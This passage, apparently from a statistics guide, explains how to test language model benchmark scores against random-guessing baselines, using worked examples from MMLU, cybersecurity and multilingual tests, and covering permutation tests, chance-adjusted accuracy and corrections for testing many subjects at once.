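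The choice of guesser matters much more for a weak model on the benchmark's other half, which has 588 questions about threat intelligence reports with up to six options each. Deason and colleagues give a baseline of 1.7% for the two-step guesser and 2.9% for one who always ticks two options, the most common number of correct answers (256 questions). But always ticking one option scores higher, because there are only six single options and 15 possible pairs. It succeeds on a sixth of the 201 questions with one correct answer, which gives 201/588 × 1/6 = 5.7%, almost twice their upper figure. To find the best number of options to tick, divide the share of questions with that many correct answers by the number of possible sets of that size. The number with the highest result is best, and it need not be the most common one.

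*Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) reports a score of 5.95% for Qwen3-4B on these questions, which is 35 correct out of 588. The p-value is about 0.00005 against a guesser who ticks two options and 0.42 against one who ticks a single option, so whether the score is strong evidence of skill depends on the choice of baseline.

The paper's other metric, the Jaccard score, supports the same conclusion. It gives partial credit by dividing the number of options that are both ticked and correct by the number that are either. If *K* of the six options are correct, a single random tick is correct with probability *K*/6 and then scores 1/*K*, so the average is 1/6, or 16.7%, whatever *K* is. Qwen3-4B averaged less than this, at 10.12%. One possible explanation is that many of its replies contained no readable answer.

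The safest baseline is the highest expected score of any guessing method that ignores the question, here 5.7%. The same reasoning gave 25% for the four-option test, where the null hypothesis also allowed lower rates. The 5.7% baseline assumes a guesser who knows how the correct answers are distributed. It still suits a model without that knowledge, because the model can use a good guessing method by accident, for instance by habitually ticking one option.

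### Items with different numbers of options

Some benchmarks mix questions with different numbers of options. TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, has between 2 and 12 options per question, according to *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues, 2025). A random guesser's chance of answering correctly then varies by question, so the number of correct answers follows the Poisson binomial distribution instead of the binomial. The Poisson binomial distribution describes the number of successes in independent trials with different chances of success.

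Let *c*ᵢ be the chance of guessing item *i*, usually one divided by its number of options. Each item adds *c*ᵢ to the expected number of right answers and *c*ᵢ(1 − *c*ᵢ) to the variance, the square of the standard deviation. So

mean = Σ *c*ᵢ  and  variance = Σ *c*ᵢ(1 − *c*ᵢ)

Suppose a test has 50 two-option items and 50 ten-option items. Random guessing gets 25 + 5 = 30 items right on average, so the baseline is 30%. This is the average of the chances for each item, not the chance for an item with the average number of options (one in six, or 16.7%). The variance of the number correct is 50 × 0.25 + 50 × 0.09 = 17. A binomial distribution with 100 items and a 30% chance has the same mean but a variance of 100 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 21.

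The variances differ by 4 because the binomial treats the test as if a coin toss decided whether each item had two options or ten. Some tests would then contain more two-option items than others, which would add to the spread of scores. Here the number of two-option items is always 50, so this extra variation is absent. *The Poisson binomial distribution* (2019) shows that, in general, the variance is smaller than the binomial variance by the sum of the squared differences between each item's chance of a correct guess and the average chance. In the example, that is 100 × 0.2² = 4.

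To find the whole distribution, start with no items and add them one at a time. After each new item, the probability of having *k* right is the old probability of *k* times the chance of missing the new item, plus the old probability of *k* − 1 times the chance of guessing it. A few lines of Python do this for the example:

```
import numpy as np
chances = [1/2]*50 + [1/10]*50
dist = np.array([1.0])
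for c in chances:
    dist = np.convolve(dist, [1 - c, c])
print(dist[38:].sum())   # probability of 38 or more right: 0.036
```

| Right answers out of 100 | p-value, Poisson binomial | p-value, binomial at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | 0.059 | 0.080 |
| 38 | 0.036 | 0.053 |

A score of 38 is significant at the 0.05 level in the correct test, while the binomial test requires 39. The binomial test is stricter than it should be here, and this is true in general. A theorem by Wassily Hoeffding, set out in *Another look at binomial and related distributions* (2023), implies that the binomial p-value is never too small for a score at least one item above the guesser's mean, as long as that mean is at least one. Using the binomial test with the average chance will therefore sometimes miss a real advantage but won't overstate one. The gap between the two tests shrinks when the chances of guessing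 each item correctly are similar, and it hardly matters with a mix of four-option and five-option questions.

The method also works for tasks other than multiple choice. *Inherent Biases in Reference based Evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction* (2018) proposed the same distribution for significance tests on corrected sentences, where each sentence has its own probability of matching one of the listed corrections.

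### Unbalanced answer keys

A guesser can favor some options over others. Some systems always choose the first option, and others always give the most common label. If the right answer is in position *j* for a share *q*ⱼ of questions, and the guesser picks position *j* a share *g*ⱼ of the time regardless of the question, the expected score is the sum of *g*ⱼ × *q*ⱼ over all positions.

For a uniform guesser, every *g*ⱼ is 1/*K*, and since the *q*ⱼ sum to 1, the expected score is 1/*K* for any answer key. Yauney and Mimno (2024) prove this in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*. Always choosing position *j* scores *q*ⱼ, so the best fixed choice scores the largest *q*ⱼ.

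If a test has 100 four-option questions and the answer is C for 40 of them and each other letter for 20, a uniform guesser averages 25%, a system that always answers C scores 40%, and one that always answers A scores 20%. The exact binomial test with a 25% baseline gives the system that always answers C a p-value of 0.0007, even though its answers don't depend on the questions.

Shuffling the options fixes this. If the tester puts each question's options in a random order, the right answer is equally likely to land in any of the *K* positions. A content-blind system is then right with probability 1/*K* whichever position it picks, and every *q*ⱼ averages 1/*K*. Each question gets its own shuffle, so the results are also independent. The number of right answers therefore follows the binomial distribution exactly, and the ordinary test is valid for every content-blind strategy.

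Shuffling the answer options once still leaves some imbalance. With 100 four-option questions, the most common position holds about 30 of the right answers on average. The binomial test accounts for this chance variation in a single model's result. But if many models take the test with the same shuffled key, all those that favor the most common position benefit together. A tester can avoid this by reshuffling for each model or by placing exactly 25 right answers in each position.

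Models favor certain answer positions. *MUSEBENCH* (Fan, Seo and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on 1,407 questions about film, art, theater and games, each with at least five options. Position A held 15.9% of the correct answers but received 30.9% of the models' choices. This bias did not raise their scores because the correct answers were spread almost evenly over the first five positions, but it would have if the answer key had favored A.

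Shuffling can't help when the labels have fixed meanings. If 90% of the comments in a moderation test are harmless, a system that always answers "harmless" scores 90% in any order, and that is the baseline to beat. A designer can sometimes remove the advantage by weighting the questions. In a medical task described in *Evaluating LLMs Across Multi-Cognitive Levels* (2025), the model sees a proposed answer to a question with *N* options, decides whether it is right, and if not, chooses another. Let a guesser accept the proposal with probability *p*. On questions with a right proposal, the guesser succeeds with probability *p*. On the others the guesser must reject the proposal and then find the answer among the remaining *N* − 1 options, with probability (1 − *p*)/(*N* − 1). If the first group has a total weight of *α* and the second 1 − *α*, the expected score is

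*αp* + (1 − *α*)(1 − *p*)/(*N* − 1)

The expected score stops depending on *p* when *α* = 1/*N*, and is then 1/*N* for every guesser. With four options, questions with a correct proposal get a quarter of the weight and the rest get three quarters.

Asking each question more than once also reduces the credit a model gets for guessing. Cavalin and colleagues wrote altered versions of every question by reordering, removing or replacing wrong options, and counted a question as correct only if the model answered all versions correctly. On a medical benchmark, this lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by at least 10 percentage points. For four-option questions, the expected accuracy of random guessing would fall from 25% to about 1.6% if each question were asked in three random orders.

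### The best of several prompts

A tester who tries ten prompts and reports the best score should compare it with the best score among ten random guessers. Yauney and Mimno worked out this baseline. If a guesser gets fewer than *k* right with probability *F*, then *t* independent guessers all get fewer than *k* right with probability *F*ᵗ, so the p-value for a best score of *k* is 1 − *F*ᵗ.

On the 20-question test with a 25% baseline, eight right answers had a p-value of 0.102. If that is the best score from ten prompts, the p-value is 0.66, and it takes 11 right answers rather than nine to get below 0.05. Choosing the best prompt also raises the score expected from guessing. For example, on 100 two-option questions, the best of ten guessers averages 57.5%.

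Yauney and Mimno ran six small language models on 16 tasks with up to 200 prompts each. The best prompt beat the standard random baseline in 255 of 288 experiments, but in 56 of those (22%) it did not beat the expected best score from as many random guessers as there were prompts. This second baseline is somewhat too strict when prompts resemble each other, because one model's answers to similar prompts vary less than independent guesses do. It also doesn't apply to a score on questions that weren't used to choose the prompt.

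### Metrics other than accuracy

Every metric has its own baseline. Consider a test in which the right answer is "yes" for 10% of items. The F1 score for "yes" combines precision, the share of the system's "yes" answers that are right, and recall, the share of the true "yes" items that it finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A system that always answers yes has a precision of 0.1 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.2/1.1 = 0.18. Random guessing with a fair coin has the same precision and a recall of 0.5, so its F1 is 0.1/0.6 = 0.17. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no". The figures below use expected counts, so averages on a small test will differ a little.

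| Guessing method | Accuracy | F1 for "yes" | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 10% | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Coin flip | 50% | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| "Yes" one time in ten | 82% | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Always "no" | 90% | 0 | 0.47 |

The best guessing strategy depends on the metric. A system can reach an F1 of 0.18 or an accuracy of 90% without reading the questions.

F1 rewards systems that select too many options. On a question where three of six options are right, selecting all six gives an F1 of 67%. On MuseBench's game questions with several correct options, the model LongVU had an F1 of 67.64% but selected exactly the right set only 1.72% of the time. It found 91.65% of the correct options, which suggests that it selected nearly every option. Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower F1, 59.59%, but selected exactly the right set 18.36% of the time.

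Partial credit also raises the baseline. *FactoryBench* (2026), a test about industrial machines, includes questions with four true-or-false parts, on which random answers earn half the credit on average. Its ordering questions ask the model to put four items in order. A random order puts one item in its correct place on average, whatever the length of the list, so the baseline is one in four.

### The permutation test

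For many metrics there is no simple formula for the guesser's distribution. A permutation test produces one by shuffling. It works as follows:

1. Calculate the metric from the system's answers and the answer key.
2. Shuffle the answer key across the items, leaving the system's answers where they are. Any connection between answers and questions is now accidental.
3. Calculate the metric again with the shuffled key.
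4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, say 9,999.
5. Count the shuffles that scored at least as high as the real key, add one, and divide by 10,000. The result is the p-value.

The added one counts the real key as one of the possible arrangements, so the p-value can never be zero. In Python, with `metric` standing for any scoring function:

```
rng = np.random.default_rng(0)
observed = metric(key, answers)
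scores = [metric(rng.permutation(key), answers) for _ in range(9999)]
p = (1 + sum(s >= observed for s in scores)) / 10000
```

Suppose a test has 40 items, four of them truly "yes". The system labels eight items "yes", including three of those four. Its precision is 3/8, its recall is 3/4, and its F1 is 0.50. There are 91,390 ways to place four "yes" labels among 40 items. Exactly three fall on the system's eight picks in 56 × 32 = 1,792 of them, and all four do in another 70, which makes 1,862 ways to get at least three. The p-value is 1,862/91,390 = 0.020.

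Shuffling the key does not change how often the system gives each answer. A system that always answers yes gets the same F1 after every shuffle, so its p-value is 1, as it is for the system that always answered C. The permutation test therefore compares a system with random guessing that gives each answer as often as the system does, which is a stricter comparison than uniform guessing when the answer key is unbalanced.

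If some items have two options and others ten, the analyst should shuffle the answer key only among items with the same number of options. Otherwise a two-option item may receive the answer "H". Related items, such as several questions about one passage, need even more care. Yauney and Mimno describe an older version of the permutation test, in which researchers retrain a classifier on each shuffled set of labels. A language model that is already trained needs no retraining, so the analyst can reuse its saved answers.

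### Chance-adjusted accuracy

A score of 50% means nothing on a two-option test and a lot on a ten-option test. Chance-adjusted accuracy puts them on one scale. With accuracy *a* and baseline *c*, it is

(*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

After correcting for chance, guessing scores 0 on average and a perfect system scores 1. With a 25% baseline, 8 correct answers out of 20 give a corrected score of (0.40 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.20.

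Negative marking in school exams uses the same idea. In the version described in *Check The Scoreboard* (2026), a question with *n* options gives one point for a right answer and takes off 1/(*n* − 1) for a wrong one, so a random guess scores zero on average. With four options, 8 right and 12 wrong answers give 8 − 12/3 = 4 points out of 20, again 0.20. The difference is that the exam rule also lets the test-taker skip a question for zero points.

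The adjusted score measures the share of questions a system can answer without guessing only if it guesses at random among all the options on the rest. If that share is *s*, the system's expected accuracy is *s* + (1 − *s*)*c*, and solving for *s* gives the formula above. Under this assumption, the system could answer 20% of the questions without guessing. But a system that can rule out two of four options on every question and then guesses gets half the questions right on average, for an adjusted score of 0.33, even though it may not be able to answer a single question outright.

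When items have different numbers of options, the adjusted score also depends on whether the adjustment comes before or after averaging. Suppose a system gets 40 of the 50 two-option items right and 5 of the 50 ten-option items. Its overall accuracy is 45% against a baseline of 30%, which adjusts to 0.21. Adjusting each item first gives 0.60 for the two-option half and 0 for the other, which average to 0.30. Fan and colleagues adjust each item first. A report should state which method it uses.

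Rescaling does not remove sampling error, because it divides the standard error by 1 − *c* along with the score. For eight right out of 20, the standard error grows from 0.110 to 0.146, and the Wilson interval of 21.9% to 61.3% becomes −0.04 to 0.48. The rescaled interval contains 0 exactly when the original contains 25%, and the p-value is still 0.102. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) examines whether models agree with their own earlier output, and uses adjusted scores to compare tests with different chance levels. On one of these tests, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.31 with a standard error of 0.21, which is only about one and a half standard errors above chance.

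Adjusted scores from tests with fewer options are also noisier. For a guesser, the standard error of the adjusted score is √(*c*/(1 − *c*)) divided by √*n*. With 100 items, that is 10 points with two options, 5.8 with four and 3.3 with ten. Readers who see the three adjusted scores side by side may give them equal weight.

An adjusted score is also only as accurate as its baseline. Qwen3-4B's 5.95% on the threat intelligence questions adjusts to 4.3% with the lowest published baseline and to 0.3% with the single-tick baseline. A tester can check a baseline by scoring a system known to have no skill, as *FactoryBench* did with a simple program that uses no language model. The program's adjusted scores were 4.3% and −0.2% on the first two levels and 6.2% on the third, where the excess came from one question template that accepted too wide a range of answers.

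Because the noise depends on *c*, lowering the baseline does more than rescaling the scores. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) proposes putting the options of several questions into one shared list. Five four-option questions would share 20 options, which lowers the chance of guessing each answer from 25% to 5%. A model that recognizes the right answers loses no points, but one that only picks the least unlikely of four options may now choose the answer to another question. This requires no new questions, and on 100 items it reduces the standard error of a guesser's adjusted score from 5.8 points to roughly 2.3.

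## The 57 subjects of MMLU: testing every sub-task against chance

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected the questions from free online sources, such as practice material for the US medical licensing exam (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2020, *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*). Every question has four options, so the random baseline is 25%. The test set has 14,079 questions, with an average of about 247 per subject and at least 100 in every subject.

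To find out which subjects a system knows something about, a tester has to run 57 significance tests. With that many tests, a few will probably come out significant by chance.

### From 25% to above 90%

In 2020 most models scored about 25% on MMLU. Hendrycks and colleagues tested four sizes of GPT-3. The three smaller versions averaged 25.9%, 24.9% and 26.0%, and the largest averaged 43.9%. The largest model's scores ranged from 69% on US Foreign Policy to 26% on College Chemistry, and nine of its ten weakest subjects involved calculation. Crowd workers without special training got 34.5%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would get about 90%.

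Leading models have since reached that level. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) lists scores of 86.4% for GPT-4 (March 2023), 88.7% for GPT-4o (May 2024) and 91.8% for OpenAI's o1 (December 2024). Memorization may explain part of these scores. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) checked six frontier models for signs of memorized questions and flagged an average of 72.5% of the sampled MMLU questions. A model that has memorized the answers still scores above chance, but its score is weaker evidence of how it would do on new questions.

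Strong models also do well on translated versions of MMLU. Artificial Analysis' *Global-MMLU-Lite Benchmark* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scores 93.2% on Global-MMLU-Lite, a short version of the test in languages that include Swahili, Yoruba and Burmese.

### Where scores are still close to chance

Scores near 25% still occur with small models and less common languages. In *Multilingual Knowledge Transfer under Data Constraints via Lexical Interventions*, Sedova, Schluter and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 2.7 billion parameters. They report that most of the models' scores on Global MMLU, a translated version of the exam, fell between 25% and 28%. *Kakugo* (2026) tried nine kinds of extra training data on a small model. The model's Sinhala score was 30.4% before the training and between 30.3% and 32.3% after it.

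Tibetan has been harder still. *TLUE* (Gao, Huang et al., 2025) tested 13 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to DeepSeek-R1, on a Tibetan exam modeled on MMLU, with 11,528 questions in 67 subjects. Nine of the 13 scored below 25%. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Average of the five groups | STEM | Humanities | Social sciences | Other | China-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 34.0% | 28.0% | 36.3% | 39.3% | 34.0% | 32.1% |
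| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 30.1% | 25.8% | 29.7% | 35.9% | 29.6% | 29.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.5% | 23.6% | 32.0% | 33.7% | 29.9% | 28.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 25.1% | 23.9% | 24.3% | 25.6% | 27.6% | 24.1% |
| GPT-4o | 16.0% | 12.7% | 16.4% | 18.0% | 16.9% | 16.0% |

The scoring counts a question without a valid answer as wrong, whereas the 25% baseline assumes an answer to every question, so GPT-4o's 16% doesn't mean that it is worse than a guesser at picking the right answer.

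Changing the question format can also push scores toward chance. *None of the Others* (2025) replaced the right option in each question with "none of the others". After a correction for chance, many of the weaker models' scores on individual MMLU subjects were around zero or below.

### One subject of 100 questions

Many MMLU subjects have exactly 100 questions. A guesser gets 25 right on average, with a standard error of 4.3, and the exact binomial test gives these p-values:

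| Right out of 100 | p-value |
|---|---|
| 26 | 0.4465 |
| 32 | 0.0694 |
| 33 | 0.0446 |
| 34 | 0.0276 |
| 35 | 0.0164 |
| 36 | 0.0094 |
| 37 | 0.0052 |
| 39 | 0.0014 |
| 40 | 0.0007 |
| 41 | 0.0003 |

On a subject with 100 questions, a model needs at least 33 right answers to beat chance at the 0.05 level. The largest GPT-3 model scored 26% on College Chemistry, which is consistent with guessing, and 35% on College Mathematics, which has a p-value of 0.016. On a subject of average size, with 247 questions, 74 right answers (30%) would be enough.

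Most single-subject results are less borderline than these. *YourBench* (2025) reports that Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, scored 44.1% on MMLU's astronomy questions with a standard error of 4.0 points, almost five standard errors above chance.

### Fifty-seven tests at once

Suppose each of the 57 subjects had 100 questions and a system guessed every answer. It would get at least 33 right, enough to pass, in a given subject with probability 0.0446, so on average it would pass 57 × 0.0446 = 2.5 subjects. If the test's false positive rate were exactly 5%, the average would be 2.85. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) does the same calculation for 60 tests and gets three false positives.

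If the subjects are independent, the probability that the guesser passes none of them is 0.9554⁵⁷ = 0.074. It therefore passes at least one about 93% of the time and five or more about 11% of the time. In 61% of such exams, its best subject score is 35 or higher, the score that looked convincing for College Mathematics. A model reported to perform significantly above chance on three subjects, after tests on all 57, may be guessing.

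The family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive in a set of tests, is 93% here, although each test has an error rate below 5%.

How many tests to count depends on the claim. If a tester decided beforehand to look only at College Chemistry, that is one test, and 33 correct answers are enough to pass it, but a tester who searches the whole table for good results has run every test in it. In the Tibetan study, the full table would hold 13 × 67 = 871 tests, and 13 models guessing at random would pass about 40 of them.

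### Three corrections, worked on six p-values

Six subjects are enough to show how the usual corrections work. If a system answers 41, 37, 36, 34, 33 and 26 out of 100 questions correctly on the six subjects, five of the scores are significantly above chance at the 0.05 level without correction. Each correction replaces 0.05 with its own stricter limits.

| Right out of 100 | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
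|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 0.0003 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| 37 | 0.0052 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| 36 | 0.0094 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| 34 | 0.0276 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| 33 | 0.0446 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| 26 | 0.4465 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |
| Subjects that pass | 5 without correction | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so a subject passes if its p-value is at most 0.05/6 = 0.0083. The subjects with 41 and 37 pass. A subject on which the model guesses has at most a 0.0083 chance of passing. Adding this chance over six subjects gives a family-wise error rate of at most 5%, whether or not the subjects are related. Similarly, if each subject gets a one-sided 99.17% interval instead of a 95% one, all six intervals contain their subjects' true accuracies at least 95% of the time.

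Holm's procedure controls the same error rate and is never less sensitive. It works through the p-values from the smallest up:

1. Compare the smallest p-value with 0.05/6.
2. If it passes, compare the next with 0.05/5, then 0.05/4, and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value that fails. That subject and all those after it fail.

Here 0.0003, 0.0052 and 0.0094 pass, and 0.0276 fails against 0.0167, so the procedure stops with three subjects. The limits can loosen without raising the chance of any false positive above 5%. Suppose the model is really guessing on four of the six subjects. When the procedure reaches the first of those four, it has passed at most the other two, so the limit is at most 0.05/4. The chance that any of the four p-values falls below 0.05/4 is at most 5%.

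The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls a weaker quantity, the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant, counted as zero when no results are declared significant. The limit for the *r*-th smallest of *m* p-values is *r* × 0.05/*m*. The tester finds the largest *r* whose p-value is within its limit, and declares that subject and all those with smaller p-values significant. In the example, the fifth p-value (0.0446) exceeds its limit of 0.0417, but the fourth (0.0276) is within its limit of 0.0333, so four subjects are declared significant.

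Because the search starts at the bottom of the list, a subject can pass without meeting its own limit. If the weakest subject had scored 33 instead of 26, its p-value would be 0.0446, which is within the last limit of 0.05. All six subjects would then pass, including the fifth, which misses its own limit.

The limits follow from a rough calculation. If *r* subjects pass at a limit of *r* × 0.05/*m*, the expected number of them on which the model is only guessing is at most *m* times that limit. This equals 0.05*r*, or 5% of the subjects that passed. The guarantee of at most 5% holds for independent tests and some kinds of positive dependence. It applies to the list as a whole, and the weaker results in the list are more likely to be wrong than the stronger ones.

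### What the corrections cost on 57 subjects

With 57 tests, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/57 = 0.00088, so a 100-question subject needs 40 correct answers instead of 33 to be significantly above chance. GPT-3's 35% on College Mathematics is no longer significant. Under Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg, the required score depends on how many subjects do well. The table shows the lowest score that can pass for a given number of passing subjects.

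| Subjects that pass | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 10 | 40 | 40 | 37 |
| 29 | 40 | 39 | 35 |
| 50 | 40 | 37 | 34 |
| 57 | 40 | 33 | 33 |

Holm hardly differs from Bonferroni until most subjects pass the test. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) compared the corrections in an experiment on detecting bias toward combinations of personal attributes, where the researchers had planted the effects and so knew which were real. Holm flagged almost the same combinations as Bonferroni. Benjamini-Hochberg found more of the planted effects, but a much larger share of its flags were false.

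The choice of correction can change a conclusion. *ProactBench* (2026) tested 36 correlations between benchmark scores across 16 models. Six of them were between Recovery, one of its own measures, and existing benchmarks. Three of the six were significant both without correction and under Benjamini-Hochberg, but none were significant under Holm.

Holm is the natural choice for a statement that names subjects, such as "the model has learned some law and some medicine", because a reader will take each named subject as a finding. Benjamini-Hochberg suits a first screening, where someone will test the listed subjects again on new questions. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026) used Holm for its conclusions and Benjamini-Hochberg to check whether those conclusions depended on the stricter method.

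### Four different claims

"The system beats chance on MMLU" can mean several things, and each needs its own test. The scores below assume 57 subjects with 100 questions each.

| Claim | Condition | Score needed |
|---|---|---|
| It beats chance on average | One binomial test on all 5,700 questions | 1,480 right (26.0%) |
| It beats chance on at least one subject | 57 × the smallest p-value is at most 0.05 | 40 in the best subject |
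| It beats chance on at least 29 subjects | 29 × the 29th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 | 39 in the 29th-best subject |
| It beats chance on every subject | The largest p-value is at most 0.05 | 33 in the worst subject |

It is easiest to show that the average is above chance, because the average uses all the questions, but the result is also easy to misread. On the real test, with 14,079 questions, the standard error for a guesser is 0.36 points, so the smallest GPT-3's score of 25.9% is about two and a half standard errors above chance. Hendrycks and colleagues call that score near random, which is reasonable because the excess is less than one point and could come from favoring one letter if the answer key were slightly unbalanced.

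The average can be well above chance even when many subjects are at chance. A system that gets 60% in ten subjects and guesses in the other 47 averages 31.1%, which is more than ten standard errors above 25% on 5,700 questions. DeepSeek-V3 averaged 29.5% on the Tibetan test, far above chance for a test of that size, but scored 23.6% on the STEM group. Arithmetically, even o1's 91.8% on the English test could come from 93% in 56 subjects and 25% in the last one.

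The average also depends on how the tester weights the subjects. For *LAG-MMLU*, Etori, Lu and colleagues (2025) drew 500 MMLU questions at random, and 57 of them (11%) were from professional law. Weighting every question equally therefore gives law about six times the weight it would have if every subject counted equally.

Their benchmark also shows that a model can beat chance on average without the data showing which subjects it knows. They translated the 500 questions into Latvian and Giriama, a language of coastal Kenya. OpenAI's o1 got 92.8% in English, 88.8% in Latvian and 70.8% in Giriama. They single out Mistral Large as weak on the translated questions, at 35.6%, but on 500 questions that is still more than five standard errors above chance. With 55 subjects and about nine questions in each, though, a model would need to get eight out of nine right in a single subject to pass Bonferroni.

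If the average of the true rates is above 25%, at least one subject's true rate must be too, so a significant average is also evidence that at least one subject is above chance. But the two tests are sensitive to different patterns. A system with a true rate of 28% in every subject would average about five standard errors above chance, yet in about two-thirds of exams none of its subjects would reach 40 correct answers. A system that got 50 right in one subject and 25 in each of the others would average 25.4%, which is not significant, but its one good subject would easily pass the Bonferroni threshold.

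The claim that a system beats chance in every subject needs no correction for multiple tests. It is false if even one subject is at chance, and a tester would make it by mistake only if the system passed that subject, which happens at most 5% of the time however many other subjects there are. Extra tests only make the claim harder to establish. A system with a true rate of 40% everywhere gets 33 or more answers right in a given subject 94% of the time, but in all 57 subjects only about 3% of the time. With a true rate of 50%, it would pass all 57 in about 99% of exams. Failing to pass every subject therefore doesn't show that any subject is at chance.

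### Counting the subjects above chance

The remaining claim, and the one benchmark authors make most often, is that a system does better than chance on some number of sub-tasks. If we count the p-values below 0.05, a pure guesser will appear to beat chance on an average of 2.5 of the 57 subjects. *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (Dror, Baumer and colleagues, 2017) examines this practice in papers that compare two language-processing programs on many datasets, to find out on how many datasets one program is really better, and on which ones.

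Their method tests the claim that at least *u* of *N* effects are real. Statisticians call its null hypothesis, that fewer than *u* are real, a partial conjunction hypothesis. Dror and colleagues take two p-values for it from Benjamini and Heller (2008). With the *N* p-values in order from smallest to largest, the Bonferroni version is

p(at least *u* of *N*) = (*N* − *u* + 1) × (the *u*-th smallest p-value)

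The multiplier *N* − *u* + 1 guards against the case where only *u* − 1 subjects are really above chance. The model is then guessing on the other *N* − *u* + 1 subjects, and the *u*-th smallest p-value can be tiny only if at least one of those subjects has a tiny p-value. Bonferroni's correction over those subjects limits the probability of that happening. With *u* = 1 the formula is the ordinary Bonferroni correction, and with *u* = *N* it is the largest p-value with no correction, which is the rule for claiming that every subject is above chance.

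The other version uses Fisher's method. It adds up the natural logarithms of the *u*-th smallest p-value and all the larger ones, then multiplies the sum by −2. If the model is guessing on all of those subjects and the subjects are independent, the result follows a chi-squared distribution with 2(*N* − *u* + 1) degrees of freedom. The combined p-value is the probability that this distribution gives a value at least that large.

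A tester who fixed *u* in advance needs only one of these p-values. To estimate the number of real effects, the tester starts at *u* = 1 and increases *u* while the p-value is at or below 0.05. The estimate is the last *u* that passes, and the probability that it is too high is at most 5%.

For the six subjects with 41, 37, 36, 34, 33 and 26 right, the results are:

| At least *u* subjects | Bonferroni version | Fisher version |
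|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 × 0.0003 = 0.0019 | below 0.0001 |
| 2 | 5 × 0.0052 = 0.026 | 0.0001 |
| 3 | 4 × 0.0094 = 0.038 | 0.0020 |
| 4 | 3 × 0.0276 = 0.083 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 2 × 0.0446 = 0.089 | 0.098 |

The Bonferroni version supports "at least three of the six subjects" and the Fisher version "at least four". This code prints both columns:

```
import numpy as np
from scipy.stats import binom, combine_pvalues
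right = np.array([41, 37, 36, 34, 33, 26])
p = np.sort(binom.sf(right - 1, 100, 0.25))
N = len(p)
for u in range(1, N + 1):
    print(u, (N - u + 1) * p[u - 1], combine_pvalues(p[u - 1:])[1])
```

To identify which subjects beat chance, Dror and colleagues recommend Holm's procedure, which always finds the same number as the Bonferroni estimate. The Fisher estimate is often higher but does not identify the subjects. The subjects with the four smallest p-values cannot be assumed to be the four that Fisher's method counts, because the method does not control the error for any particular subject.

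To show the problem with naive counting, they simulated 100 comparisons with no real differences and repeated this 1,000 times. Counting p-values below 0.05 overstated the number of real effects, which was zero, in 96.3% of runs. The Fisher version did so in 2.1% and the Bonferroni version in 0.1%. For independent tests, the paper's formula gives 99.4% for naive counting, and the other two figures should be close to 5%. All three simulated figures are lower, so the simulation probably differed in some way from its description. This hardly matters, because the gap between naive counting and the other two methods is so wide.

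Their real data include a comparison of two parsers, programs that work out the grammatical structure of sentences, on seven kinds of English text. The Mate parser was more accurate than Redshift on all seven, by 0.4 to 1.0 percentage points. The last two columns below show the results of applying the formulas to the published p-values.

| Type of text | p-value | *u* | Bonferroni version | Fisher version |
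|---|---|---|---|---|
| News magazines | 0.0046 | 1 | 0.032 | 0.0003 |
| Newswire | 0.0376 | 2 | 0.226 | 0.004 |
| Web text | 0.0823 | 3 | 0.412 | 0.012 |
| Telephone conversations | 0.0912 | 4 | 0.365 | 0.024 |
| Pivot text | 0.0969 | 5 | 0.291 | 0.045 |
| Broadcast conversations | 0.0979 | 6 | 0.196 | 0.083 |
| Broadcast news | 0.1662 | 7 | 0.166 | 0.166 |

Naive counting gives two datasets on which Mate is better, the Bonferroni version gives one, and the Fisher version gives five. Naive counting understates the evidence here. Five of the p-values are between 0.08 and 0.17 and unconvincing alone, but seven p-values this low would be very unlikely if Mate were better on only a few kinds of text. Holm's procedure identifies only the news magazines as a dataset on which Mate is better.

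Dror and colleagues designed their method to compare two programs, but it takes just a list of p-values as input. It requires only that, for any threshold *t*, a p-value for a true null hypothesis is at or below *t* with probability at most *t*. The exact binomial test against chance meets this requirement. On a 100-question subject, a guesser's p-value is 0.05 or less only 4.5% of the time, so the results are slightly conservative. The test also meets the requirement when sub-tasks have different baselines, as long as each p-value is calculated from its own sub-task's baseline.

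The choice between the Fisher and Bonferroni versions depends on whether the sub-tasks are independent. In a second simulation, where two-thirds of the 100 comparisons were correlated with others, the Fisher version overstated the number of real effects in 23.4% of runs and the Bonferroni version in 4.6%. Dror and colleagues treat datasets as independent if they share no examples and none is a transformation of another. MMLU's subjects mostly meet this definition, though high school, college and professional versions of the same subject may share sources. English and Latvian versions of the same questions clearly don't meet it. A tester who pools several languages, or who is unsure about overlap, should use the Bonferroni version.

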